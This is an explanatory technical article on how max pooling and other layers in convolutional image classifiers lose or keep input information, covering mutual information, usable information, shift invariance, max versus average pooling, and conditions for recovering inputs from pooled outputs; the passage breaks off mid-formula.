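# Max pooling and the loss of input information in neural network classifiers

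## How an image classifier works, and what it means for a layer to lose information

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". The classic design is the convolutional neural network, a chain of fairly simple arithmetic steps (layers) whose settings come from training on labelled photographs. Each layer computes new numbers from those produced by the layer before it. By the end, most of the information in the picture is gone. For example, you can't work out the colour of the sofa under the cat from the label "tabby cat". Max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small region, is the most obvious place to look for the loss, but not the only one. Estimates of how much is lost also depend a good deal on what counts as loss.

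### One picture through VGG-16

Newer networks overtook VGG-16 in accuracy long ago, but researchers still use it to study what information layers keep because its structure is so regular. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes the network, which has thirteen convolutional layers with five max-pooling steps among them, and three more layers at the end.

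The input is a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input contains 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small block of weights. Here, each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in all three colours, so it has 27 weights. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number under it, and adds up the products and a constant. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an upright edge. A function called ReLU then replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The result is an activation, the number that one unit of the network outputs. The network repeats this at every position to produce a grid of activations, called the filter's feature map. The 64 feature maps contain 3,211,264 numbers in total.

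A second convolutional layer does the same to those 64 maps. Then comes max pooling, which cuts each feature map into 2 × 2 squares and passes on only the largest activation in each, a quarter of the numbers. The pattern repeats with more filters on smaller grids. Li, Johnson and Yeung (2018), in *CNN Architectures*, a Stanford lecture, count the values at every stage; the exact products are these:

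| Stage | Shape | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| Convolutions, block 1 | 224 × 224 × 64 | 3,211,264 |
| After pooling 1 | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 |
| Convolutions, block 2 | 112 × 112 × 128 | 1,605,632 |
| After pooling 2 | 56 × 56 × 128 | 401,408 |
| Convolutions, block 3 | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 |
| After pooling 3 | 28 × 28 × 256 | 200,704 |
| Convolutions, block 4 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 |
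| After pooling 4 | 14 × 14 × 512 | 100,352 |
| Convolutions, block 5 | 14 × 14 × 512 | 100,352 |
| After pooling 5 | 7 × 7 × 512 | 25,088 |
| First fully connected layer | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Second fully connected layer | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Class scores | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the outputs no longer correspond to positions in the image. The second layer of 4,096 activations is the penultimate layer. The final layer uses these activations to compute 1,000 weighted sums, called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of class k is e^(v_k) divided by the sum of e^(v_j) over all classes j, where v_k is the logit of class k. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest probability.

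The value counts in the right-hand column are a poor guide to how much information is lost. The first convolutional layer multiplies the count by 21, but those three million values contain no information about the picture that wasn't already in the pixels. The smaller count at the penultimate layer does show that some different inputs must produce the same activations there. If each pixel value takes 8 bits, the input has 2^1,204,224 possible states, whereas 4,096 activations stored at 32 bits each have at most 2^131,072. But nearly all of those possible inputs look like random noise, and photographs are a minute fraction of them, so counting alone can't settle whether any two photographs produce the same activations.

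### Entropy, mutual information and a limit on later layers

Information theory replaces the count of values with a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a random quantity X is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

in bits, where the sum runs over the possible values. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put it, entropy is a lower bound on the average length of the code one needs to send X to somebody else. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A label that is equally likely to be any of 1,000 classes has just under 10. If three quarters of a collection are cats and the rest dogs, the entropy of the label is only 0.81 bits, because "cat" is usually the right guess.

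Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from seeing something else:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T),

where H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once T is known. For a small example, let X be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal chances, so that H(X) = 2 bits, and let a "layer" output T = X². An output of 4 leaves two candidates, −2 and 2, and an output of 1 leaves −1 and 1. One bit of uncertainty remains either way, so I(X;T) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The size survived and the sign did not.

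*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) uses squaring to show that how much a layer keeps depends on the measure, and the same holds for these four numbers. Suppose someone has to guess X from X² with the smallest expected squared error. Positive and negative candidates are equally likely, so the best guess is always 0, which is also the best guess without seeing the output. Judged by squared error, the layer kept nothing about X, although it kept half the information in bits.

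What happens when layers follow one another? Let T₁ be the output of one layer and T₂ the output of the next, and suppose the network computes T₂ from T₁ alone. The data processing inequality then states that

I(X;T₂) ≤ I(X;T₁).

Later layers cannot hold more information about the input than earlier ones, because anything that can be worked out about the image from a layer's output T₂ can also be worked out from its input T₁ by running the layer first. The same holds for information about the correct label, or about anything else that reaches the network only through the image. In networks with shortcut connections, which let numbers skip a few layers, T₁ must include everything passed forward, including the numbers that skip layers.

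The inequality gives the direction of the change in information but not its size. If a layer can be inverted exactly, it loses no information and the two sides are equal. Mutual information is also hard to use in practice, because it treats two outputs as fully distinct even when they differ only in the seventh decimal place. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, encountered this problem with tiny black-and-white image patches. An encoder with real-valued outputs typically gives each possible patch a different output, so the mutual information is at its maximum whatever the weights are. They had to add random noise to the outputs before they could use mutual information to distinguish between encoders.

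### Three things "lost" can mean

Saying that a layer has lost some property of the image can mean three things. It can mean that two images which differ in that property produce identical outputs. It can mean that a particular decoder, a program that tries to reconstruct the property from the layer's output, fails. Or it can mean that the rest of the network ignores the property, whether or not the layer's output still contains it. Even in a very small network, one of these can be true while another is false.

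As a simple example, suppose an image has four pixels, a, b, c and d, each set to 0 or 1 by an independent coin flip. The first layer outputs a, b and c, so it loses the value of d. The second layer outputs ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). The last step adds those two numbers, so the label is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they match.

Pixel d is lost in every sense. Two images that differ only in d give the same output, so no decoder can recover d from it.

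Any decoder can read pixel c directly from the layer's output, but flipping the pixel never changes the label. It is lost only in the sense that the rest of the network does not use it.

The unusual case is whether a and b differ. The label depends only on this property, and both pixels are present, but a linear decoder can't recover it because it can only turn a weighted sum of a, b and c into a probability. Neither pixel alone is informative about the answer, and a weighted sum can't express "one or the other but not both", so the decoder's best option is to answer 50:50 every time. The property is therefore lost for this decoder, even though the network's output depends entirely on it.

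Su and Zhang formalize the distinction. A layer *encodes* a property if its mutual information with the property is above zero. A family of decoders *decodes* the property if at least one decoder in the family has an expected error below a stated tolerance. A classifier *uses* the property if forcing the property to a different value changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs. Only decoding depends on the choice of decoder, so a failed reconstruction alone is weak evidence about what a layer contains.

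Properties like pixel c are common in trained networks. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes experiments with small text models on synthetic strings, in which a classifier could predict a property from the model's activations well above chance even though the property was noise with respect to the task. Models with less capacity encoded less of this irrelevant information. Brains seem to do something similar. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work on human vision in which an object's category could be read from signals across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

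Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between the information that can be read from a network's activations and the information the network uses. They trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and represents each as a list of activations called a token, to count black squares and rectangles. To test whether the network used a token, they copied its activations from the run on one image into the run on another and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the final layers, a linear classifier could read the count from the tokens of individual objects with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens had no effect. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read from the same tokens, but copying them changed the prediction. The final-layer result is not very surprising, since a standard vision transformer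 takes its class scores from a separate summary token, and by the last layer the other tokens can no longer affect them. The middle-layer result is more instructive, but it comes from a single model on synthetic images, with about 20 image pairs for the copying test, so it shows that the mismatch occurs but not how often.

Mutual information and reconstruction can give different answers about which of two layers keeps more information. Spiridonov and colleagues modelled the input patches of four layers of ResNet-18, another convolutional network, with a Gaussian distribution, so that they could calculate both measures exactly. They compared trained filters with random ones at four noise levels per layer. In 6 of the 16 comparisons, the filters that carried more mutual information allowed the worse linear reconstruction. Mutual information increases with every independent direction of variation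 that the filters resolve, however faint, whereas reconstruction error depends mostly on the few directions in which patches vary a lot. This mechanism is general, although the comparison covered only four layers.

### Usable information, and why it can rise

If the decoder matters this much, one option is to write it into the definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do so by fixing a set V of permitted decoders. Each decoder f in V looks at T and outputs a probability for every possible value of Y. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. Write H_V(Y|T) for the lowest average penalty that any decoder in V can reach, and H_V(Y|∅) for the lowest it can reach without seeing T. The usable information that T holds about Y is the difference:

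I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|T).

If V contains every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the two can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted encrypted message. It has high mutual information with the sender's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but its usable information for an ordinary reader is about zero. Decrypting the message adds no mutual information, but it increases the information the reader can use.

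The four-pixel network is a numerical example of this. Here V is the set of linear decoders, and the label is whether a and b differ.

| Stage | Mutual information with the image | Mutual information with the label | Linearly usable information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 4 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| First layer | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Second layer | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
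| Output | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The second layer halves the information about the image but raises the linearly usable information about the label from zero to all that is available. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which relies on the fact that anyone holding T₁ could run the next layer themselves. A linear decoder can't, because running the layer and then taking a weighted sum is a nonlinear operation on T₁, which V does not include. If V already included that operation, there would be no gain. Usable information about the label never exceeds the mutual information, provided the decoders can at least match the overall frequencies of the classes.

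The usual choice for V is the set of linear decoders, partly for convenience and partly because a network's next layer also begins with weighted sums. *Use and usability* (2026) notes that this choice may be too strict for brains, since single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, or not strict enough, since real neurons connect to few others. In VGG-16, the choice is easier to justify at the final step, from the penultimate layer to the logits, because that step is exactly linear.

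In trained image classifiers, later layers make the class easier for a linear classifier to predict. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on the output of each block of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and measured how often it got the class wrong. The error was 99% on the input, 51% after the thirteenth block and 31% after the sixteenth and final block. Part of this fall is an artefact of pooling each feature map to a single number to keep the classifiers small, which left three numbers at the input and 2,048 at the final block. But the error still fell from 77% to 51% across the six blocks that all have 1,024 feature maps, and width cannot explain that fall.

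Usable information does not necessarily increase from layer to layer, however. In *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much usable information the layers of several language models held about an answer stated in the prompt, using each model's own output layer as the decoder. The amount rose over successive layers and then levelled off or fell. In one example, the correct answer, "Google", was the top candidate at layer 26, but the model answered "Apple".

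## What max pooling keeps and what it drops

Five max-pooling steps take VGG-16 from a grid of 224 × 224 positions down to 7 × 7. All five use the same operation, which has no weights and learns nothing. It has two settings, a window size k and a stride s. A k × k window moves across a feature map in steps of s positions, and at each stop it outputs the largest activation under it:

P(i, j) = max A(s·i + u, s·j + v), taken over u, v = 0, …, k − 1.

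Here A is the feature map, P is the pooled map, and rows and columns are numbered from 0. A pooling region is the set of positions the window covers at one stop. Without padding, H rows of input give ⌊(H − k)/s⌋ + 1 rows of output. VGG-16 uses k = s = 2, so its regions cover the map without overlapping. ResNet's single max-pooling step uses a 3 × 3 window with a stride of 2, so its regions overlap, and one activation can be the largest in up to four of them.

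### A 4 × 4 example

Take this feature map, with k = s = 2 and lines marking the regions:

```
3  0 | 1  0
5  2 | 0  4
-----+-----
0  0 | 2  6
0  0 | 7  1
```

The pooled map has four numbers:

```
5  4
0  7
```

The position of the selected activation within its region is called the switch.

| Region | Activations | Output | Values dropped | Switch dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3, 0, 5, 2 | 5 | 3, 0, 2 | bottom left |
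| Top right | 1, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 1, 0, 0 | bottom right |
| Bottom left | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | none (a tie) |
| Bottom right | 2, 6, 7, 1 | 7 | 2, 6, 1 | bottom left |

Each output is also an upper bound on the values that pooling dropped. The output of 5, for example, means that the other three activations in its region are at most 5. In the bottom-left region, the maximum is 0. Since ReLU never outputs a negative number, all four activations there must be 0, and pooling loses no information.

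A switch in a 2 × 2 region has four possible values, so it contains at most 2 bits, and fewer if some positions are more likely than others. Five pooling steps can therefore drop up to 10 bits of information about a feature's position. This matches the grid sizes, since each cell of the final 7 × 7 map corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 = 1,024 = 2¹⁰ positions in the original grid. Some reconstruction methods store the switches during the forward pass so they can return each surviving activation to its original position.

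The dropped values usually account for more of the loss than the switches do. Suppose the activations are independent and each is a whole number from 0 to 7, with all eight values equally likely. The 4 × 4 map then contains 48 bits. About 420 million different maps would produce the pooled output above, which leaves 28.6 bits of uncertainty. Averaged over all possible outputs, a region keeps only 2.1 of its 12 bits, which is less than a quarter even though pooling keeps one number in four. Pooling keeps a larger share of the information in real feature maps, because neighbouring activations tend to be similar and many are zero, which makes the other values easier to predict from the largest.

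### Only the selected activation receives a gradient

Max pooling also affects how a network learns. During training, an algorithm calculates how much the error would change if each activation rose slightly. These rates of change are the gradient, which the algorithm uses to adjust the weights. It works backwards from the output, so at each pooling step it has to pass the gradient from the pooled map to the map before it.

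In the example, raising the 5 to 5.01 raises the output by the same 0.01, while raising the 3 to 3.01 changes nothing. The derivative of the output is 1 with respect to the selected activation and 0 with respect to the other three. If the gradients at the four outputs are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, the map before pooling receives these:

```
0    0 | 0    0
0.2  0 | 0   -0.5
-------+---------
0.1  0 | 0    0
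0    0 | 0.3  0
```

In the tied region, software usually sends the gradient to one of the tied positions. Which one it picks makes no difference here, because the tied activations are all zero and ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its output is zero. Average pooling, which outputs the mean of each region, would instead give every activation a quarter of its region's gradient, or 0.05 each in the top-left region.

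At VGG-16's first pooling step, at most 802,816 of the 3,211,264 activations receive any gradient from a given picture. The filters still learn, because each one applies the same weights at every position and gets a gradient from the positions where it was selected. Small changes to the activations that receive no gradient don't affect the class scores at all, but larger changes can. For example, if a window's maximum is 5 and a 3 in that window rises above 5, it becomes the output and receives the gradient instead.

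### Small shifts can change the output

The usual argument for dropping position is invariance. A cat that moves slightly to the left is still a cat, so the label should not change. In the example, the 5 could move anywhere else in its region without affecting the pooled map, but moving it two places to the right would put it in the next region and change the output.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which shifting the input by one place changes the output of max pooling. Pooling the signal 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 in pairs gives 0,1,0,1. Shifting the signal one place to the right, with the last value wrapping round to the front, gives 1,0,0,1,1,0,0,1. Every pair now contains a 1, so the output is 1,1,1,1.

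Zhang explains the change by splitting max pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum at every position, with a stride of 1, which gives 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1 for the original signal. This step is harmless because shifting the input only shifts the output. This property is called equivariance, while invariance means that the output doesn't change at all. The second step keeps every other value. Starting from the first value gives 0,1,0,1, and starting from the second gives 1,1,1,1. Shifting the input by one place switches the output from one of these results to the other.

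Aliasing occurs when samples are too far apart to capture a fast-changing signal and show a false pattern instead, as when a wheel in a film seems to turn backwards. The standard remedy is to blur the signal before sampling it, but common networks leave out this step.

Because the pooled output is not fully invariant to shifts, it also keeps some information about position. This signal repeats every four places, so it has four distinct shifts, or 2 bits of position information if all are equally likely. Two of the shifts give 1,1,1,1, and the other two give 0,1,0,1 and 1,0,1,0. The pooled output therefore contains 1.5 of the 2 bits, while a perfectly invariant output would contain none.

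Zhang found that the feature maps in a small VGG network shifted exactly with the image until the first pooling step discarded positions. After that, they did so only when the image shifted by a multiple of 2 pixels, and this number doubled with each further pooling step.

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested whether such shifts change the final label. They moved 1,000 photographs by a single pixel and counted how often the top class changed. They used both ordinary crops, similar to the networks' training images, and photographs shrunk to about 100 pixels and placed on a black background. They tested two independently trained versions each of VGG-16 and ResNet-50, one from the software package PyTorch and one from Keras.

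| Network | Ordinary crop | Shrunken image on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG-16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |

These rates are high for a change that people can't see, but they don't show that max pooling in particular is the cause. VGG-16 has five max-pooling steps and ResNet-50 has one, yet VGG-16 was about as stable as ResNet-50 in one package and more stable in the other. ResNet-50 reduces its grid mainly with strided convolutions, which also skip positions because they apply a filter only at every other one.

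Training on shifted images has limited benefit. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it, so a network can do well in training by becoming stable only for pictures of that kind. Azulay and Weiss measured how closely each test image resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. The chance that the label would change was close to zero for the images that resembled their neighbours most, but approached 30% for those that resembled them least, even with ordinary crops.

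### Blurring before skipping

Zhang's remedy keeps the maximum and adds a blur before the network discards positions. In the one-dimensional example, the blur replaces each maximum with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, using weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. Keeping every other value then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original signal and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. The blur changes the difference between the outputs from 1 at half the positions to 0.25 at every position. It also makes their sums equal, at 3, when they were previously 2 and 4. Equal sums matter for networks that end by averaging each whole map, a form of global pooling.

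A VGG network trained without shifted images gave two random shifts of the same small image the same label 88.1% of the time, and a wider, five-value blur raised this to 96.3%. When the training included shifts, the blur raised consistency from 96.6% to 98.4% but slightly lowered accuracy on shifted images, from 93.8% to 93.2%. On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, the same blur made ResNet-50 more consistent by 2.1 percentage points. Its accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the blur. Zhang had not expected this gain, because blurring removes information. He suggests that blurring acts as regularization, a constraint that stops a network from fitting accidental details of its training images.

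The repair is incomplete. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred networks on their shrunken images, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. They trace this to the nonlinear steps that follow the blur. For example, blurring the signal 0,0,0,1,0,0,0 with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every other value gives 0,4,4,0. Doing the same to a copy shifted one place to the left gives 1,6,1,0. Both sum to 8, as they should. But if the next layer subtracts 5 and applies ReLU, the first becomes 0,0,0,0 and the second 0,1,0,0, so a feature appears in the second that is absent from the first. (Their table lists 6 instead of 1, the value before the subtraction, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) Blurring can't rule this out, because whether it happens depends on the weights the network has learned.

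*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes a different method, which compares the possible sampling grids and keeps the one whose values are largest overall. In Zhang's example, that is the grid with 1,1,1,1, whichever way the signal is shifted. This gives perfect invariance without blur, but the tests used shifts that wrap around the edge of the image. The guarantee doesn't cover real camera movement, where some of the scene leaves the frame and new parts enter.

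A network can also keep every position. Azulay and Weiss trained one without subsampling on small images. It was perfectly invariant, and its accuracy of about 80% was similar to that of an ordinary version. This approach takes much more computation on large photographs.

### Max against average pooling

Average pooling drops different information. It keeps a region's total but loses how that total was spread among the values. For example, the regions 5, 5, 5, 5 and 20, 0, 0, 0 have the same average, but their maxima are 5 and 20. With the independent values from 0 to 7 used earlier, the average keeps about 4.2 of a region's 12 bits, twice as many as the maximum. Average pooling would therefore be the better choice here if the aim were to keep information about the input. Early convolutional networks used it, but the field moved to max pooling because networks with max pooling classified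 better.

Boureau, Ponce and LeCun (2010), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition*, offer an explanation based on rare features. They consider a feature that is either present (1) or absent (0) at each position, with probability p, independently of the other positions. Max pooling over n positions outputs 1 if the feature appears anywhere, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose that p is 0.1 for pictures of one class and 0.01 for pictures of another:

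| Positions pooled, n | Output is 1, first class | Output is 1, second class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.039 | 0.305 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.096 | 0.556 |
| 25 | 0.928 | 0.222 | 0.706 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.634 | 0.366 |

With a single position in the pooling region, the feature is nearly always absent in both classes. With 100 positions, the first class almost always contains it, but the second class also contains it more often than not. The difference between the classes is greatest at about 25 positions. The best size is roughly proportional to 1/p, so halving both probabilities doubles the useful range of sizes. With average pooling, the difference between the expected outputs is 0.09 for any region size.

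The table overstates the advantage of max pooling because it leaves out noise. Max pooling's output here is always 0 or 1, so it varies a lot from picture to picture, while an average over many positions varies much less. Boureau and colleagues therefore divide the difference by the sum of the two standard deviations. At 10 positions, max pooling then scores 0.72 and average pooling 0.71. At 100 positions, max pooling scores 0.75 and average pooling 2.25. Max pooling has a clear advantage only when the feature is rare in one class and much rarer in the other. With probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 and 400 positions, max pooling scores 2.9 and average pooling 1.8.

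Their experiments gave similarly mixed results. They pooled hand-designed image features over whole pictures and passed the results to a linear classifier. With 256 feature types and regions of a single size, max pooling reached at most 32.7% accuracy on a set of 101 object categories, against 32.4% for average pooling. On 15 kinds of scene, average pooling was more accurate, at 69.8% against 64.8%. Giving the classifier maxima over regions of several sizes raised max pooling to 35.8% on objects and 67.1% on scenes, while the same change did not improve average pooling. A third method was more accurate than both, reaching 42.0% on objects and 72.6% on scenes. It computes the average first, then substitutes it for p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the expected maximum without the noise of a single maximum.

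Boureau and colleagues' model assumes that nearby features in an image are independent, which they acknowledge is not true. Unlike in their set-up, the filters in a trained network can also adapt to the kind of pooling that follows them. So the analysis gives a good reason why max pooling can work well with rare features, but it doesn't establish that max pooling is better in general.

### Origins, and the objection about pose

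Pooling came from the study of vision. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described "complex" cells in the cat visual cortex that respond to a pattern, such as an edge, over a small range of positions. An early use of the maximum, however, was in speech. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (King, Mixon and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1990 speech-recognition network that took the largest response within a window of time, so that a sound could come slightly early or late. In 1999, Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio proposed that complex cells compute something like a maximum over simpler cells. Their model of the visual cortex, HMAX, alternates pattern matching with max pooling, much as VGG-16 does.

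The best-known critic of pooling is Geoffrey Hinton, who objects that it discards pose, meaning the precise position, orientation and size of each part of an object. The eyes, nose and mouth must be in the right arrangement to form a face, and a network can't check the arrangement if it has discarded where the parts are. Hinton thinks a network should keep track of an object's pose as it moves, rather than try to keep its activations the same. He and his colleagues designed capsule networks to do this, using groups of units that represent both the presence of a part and its pose.

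Max pooling within small regions keeps some information about an object's pose. It treats each feature map separately, so it preserves orientation to the extent that the filters distinguish it. If one filter detects upright edges and another detects slanted ones, the pooled maps still show which of them responded. Pooling also keeps coarse position, since VGG-16 still has a 7 × 7 grid after its last pooling step. A filter in an earlier layer can also respond to a whole arrangement, such as a corner above a curve, before pooling blurs the positions of its parts. Losing the exact pose may matter little for classification, because a classifier only has to name the object and most labels don't depend on its exact pose.

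The second reply depends on the task. King and colleagues use the example of a handwritten 6, which remains a 6 after a small rotation but becomes a 9 after half a turn. They also tried to predict whether tropical cyclones would intensify rapidly, a task in which a storm's orientation is informative. Their network therefore pools only over small rotations and stays sensitive to large ones. They cite several earlier findings that networks often perform worse when they become fully invariant too early. Hinton's objection seems right about what each pooling step drops, but how much that loss matters depends on how large the pooling regions are and how early the pooling comes.

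### What max pooling can compute, and where it remains in use

Ordinary layers of ReLU units can also compute a maximum. For two numbers, a single ReLU is enough, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). For four numbers, one layer can find the larger of each pair and a second layer can compare the two results. Repeating this pairwise comparison for n numbers takes log₂ n layers, rounded up.

Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret (2023), in *Benefits of Max Pooling in Neural Networks*, studied how closely simpler operations can approximate the maximum. For four inputs between 0 and 1, the best weighted sum plus a constant is off by as much as 0.375. Combining the maxima of all smaller subsets of n inputs reduces the worst error to 1/2ⁿ, which is 1/16 for a 2 × 2 region and 1/512 for a 3 × 3 region, but the number of subsets grows exponentially with n. The approximation is worst when one activation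 is much larger than the rest. Checking whether any activation exceeds a threshold t is far easier, because a single layer can compute ReLU(x − t) for each activation x and test whether the sum is above zero.

Matoba and colleagues also repeated what was then the standard conjecture, that no network with fewer layers than the tournament can compute the maximum exactly. That turned out to be false. *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (2025) gave the first counterexamples, and Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, proved that two hidden layers suffice for any number of inputs. One is not enough for three or more. Šíma and Cabessa, in *The Power of Max Pooling Layer*, reached the same lower limit for non-negative inputs, the case that arises after a ReLU, and concluded that two convolutional layers can't replace a max-pooling layer. (They count the output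 layer, so their two layers correspond to one hidden layer.)

The new result doesn't reduce the number of hidden layers needed for VGG-16's regions of four, because the tournament already needs only two. It cuts the number from four to two for a 3 × 3 region. However, the shallow networks are complicated. Myrisiotis (2026) wrote one out for six numbers in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, with 17 units in the first hidden layer and 41 in the second. A max-pooling step finds the maximum of six numbers with five comparisons.

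Designers of image classifiers have mostly stopped using max pooling without trying to reproduce it. The counts below come from Zhang, except the one for the vision transformer, which comes from Matoba and colleagues.

| Network | Max-pooling steps | Other steps that shrink the grid |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 3 | 1 strided convolution |
| VGG (2014) | 5 | none |
| ResNet (2015) | 1 | 4 strided convolutions |
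| DenseNet (2016) | 1 | 1 strided convolution, 3 average-pooling steps |
| MobileNet-v2 (2018) | 0 | 5 strided convolutions |
| Vision transformer (2020) | 0 | cuts the image into patches at the start |

The argument for strided convolutions is that they can learn what to keep, whereas max pooling always keeps the largest activation in each region. Matoba and colleagues infer from the success of networks without max pooling that regions with one activation far above the others are uncommon in natural images. This inference is plausible but indirect, because a network trained without max pooling may have learned different features that don't require taking a maximum.

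Max pooling has become less common, but it is still used. ResNets have one max pooling step near the input, and King and colleagues built their 2026 cyclone network around a generalized form of it, aiming to learn from limited data. Newer classifiers that use less max pooling also discard information. When a ResNet halves the height and width of its grid, it usually doubles the number of feature maps, so the output has half as many numbers as the input. Unlike with max pooling, training determines which combinations of activations this step keeps.

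## Undoing max pooling: redundant filters and recorded positions

Max pooling can drop most of a layer's activations without losing any information about the input. A convolutional layer applies many filters to the same few pixels, so the remaining activations may be enough to reconstruct the input, and from it the dropped activations.

A layer with two inputs, a and b, is small enough to check by hand. It has eight filters, each of which computes a weighted sum of a and b. The filters form four pools of two, and each pool outputs its larger response, ignoring minus signs. For a = 3 and b = 1:

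| Pool | Filters | Responses | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b | 3 and 1 | 3 |
| 2 | a + b and a − b | 4 and 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2a + b and b | 7 and 1 | 7 |
| 4 | a + 2b and a | 5 and 3 | 5 |

Pooling drops half of the responses and doesn't record which filters produced the rest, but the outputs here still determine the input except for its overall sign. Pool 1 gives the size of the larger number, 3. Pool 2 always gives the sum of the two sizes, here 4, so the other number has size 1. That leaves (3, 1), (3, −1), (1, 3) and (1, −3), plus the same four with both signs flipped. Pool 3 would output 7, 5, 5 and 3 for these four, respectively. It output 7, so the input was (3, 1) or (−3, −1). If it had output 5, pool 4 would have distinguished (3, −1) from (1, 3), because it outputs 3 for the first and 7 for the second.

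The same reasoning works for any a and b. This layer is injective, meaning that different inputs give different outputs, except that an input and its negative give the same output.

### How many pools are enough

Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013), in *Signal recovery from Pooling Representations*, worked out when layers of this kind are injective. Their layer takes N numbers, x, and applies filters in K pools of L filters each. The output of pool k is

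P_k(x) = max |⟨x, f_j⟩|, taken over the filters f_j in pool k,

where ⟨x, f_j⟩ is the sum of the inputs weighted by filter f_j.

The switches here record the winning filter in each pool. In the example, filter a wins pool 1 whenever a is larger in absolute value than b. On a graph with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical, those inputs fill the left and right wedges between the diagonals. The other pools also divide the graph along lines through the origin, and together the lines cut it into narrow wedges within which no switch changes. With more than two inputs, the wedges become cones. They all meet at the origin because doubling the input x doubles every response and leaves the winners the same.

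Inside one cone, each pool always selects the same weighted sum and outputs its absolute value, so the layer is a linear map followed by absolute values. Recovering an input from such values is known as phase retrieval, an old problem that comes up in X-ray imaging. For real numbers, about 2N measurements in general position are enough to recover N inputs up to a global sign.

The outputs don't identify which cone the input was in, and two inputs in different cones might produce the same outputs. Bruna and colleagues proved that if the filter weights are independent random draws from a Gaussian distribution, this has probability zero once there are at least 4N pools. They did so by counting the equations that two inputs x and x′ must satisfy to give identical outputs.

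- If x and x′ share a switch in at least 2N − 1 pools, then each of those pools gives either ⟨x, f⟩ = ⟨x′, f⟩ or ⟨x, f⟩ = −⟨x′, f⟩. One of these must hold in at least N pools. N random filters leave no direction unmeasured, so x = x′ or x = −x′.
- If they share fewer switches than that, more than 2N pools have different winners for x and x′. Each of these gives an equation ⟨x, f⟩ = ±⟨x′, g⟩ between two unrelated filters. There are only 2N unknowns, N in x and N in x′, so random equations in this number have no solution except zero.

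The figure of 4N is sufficient but not the minimum. Counting both kinds of equation together lowers it to 2N, the number of pools in the two-input example. For a plain maximum, without absolute values, Bruna and colleagues' own bound is just over 2N, and the layer also keeps the sign.

The pool size L doesn't appear in any of these bounds. A pool could contain two filters or two thousand, and the layer would still be injective as long as there were enough pools. What L does affect is stability, meaning how much a small error in the outputs can disturb the recovered input. Bruna and colleagues measure this with a constant A for which

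A · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖P(x) − P(x′)‖,

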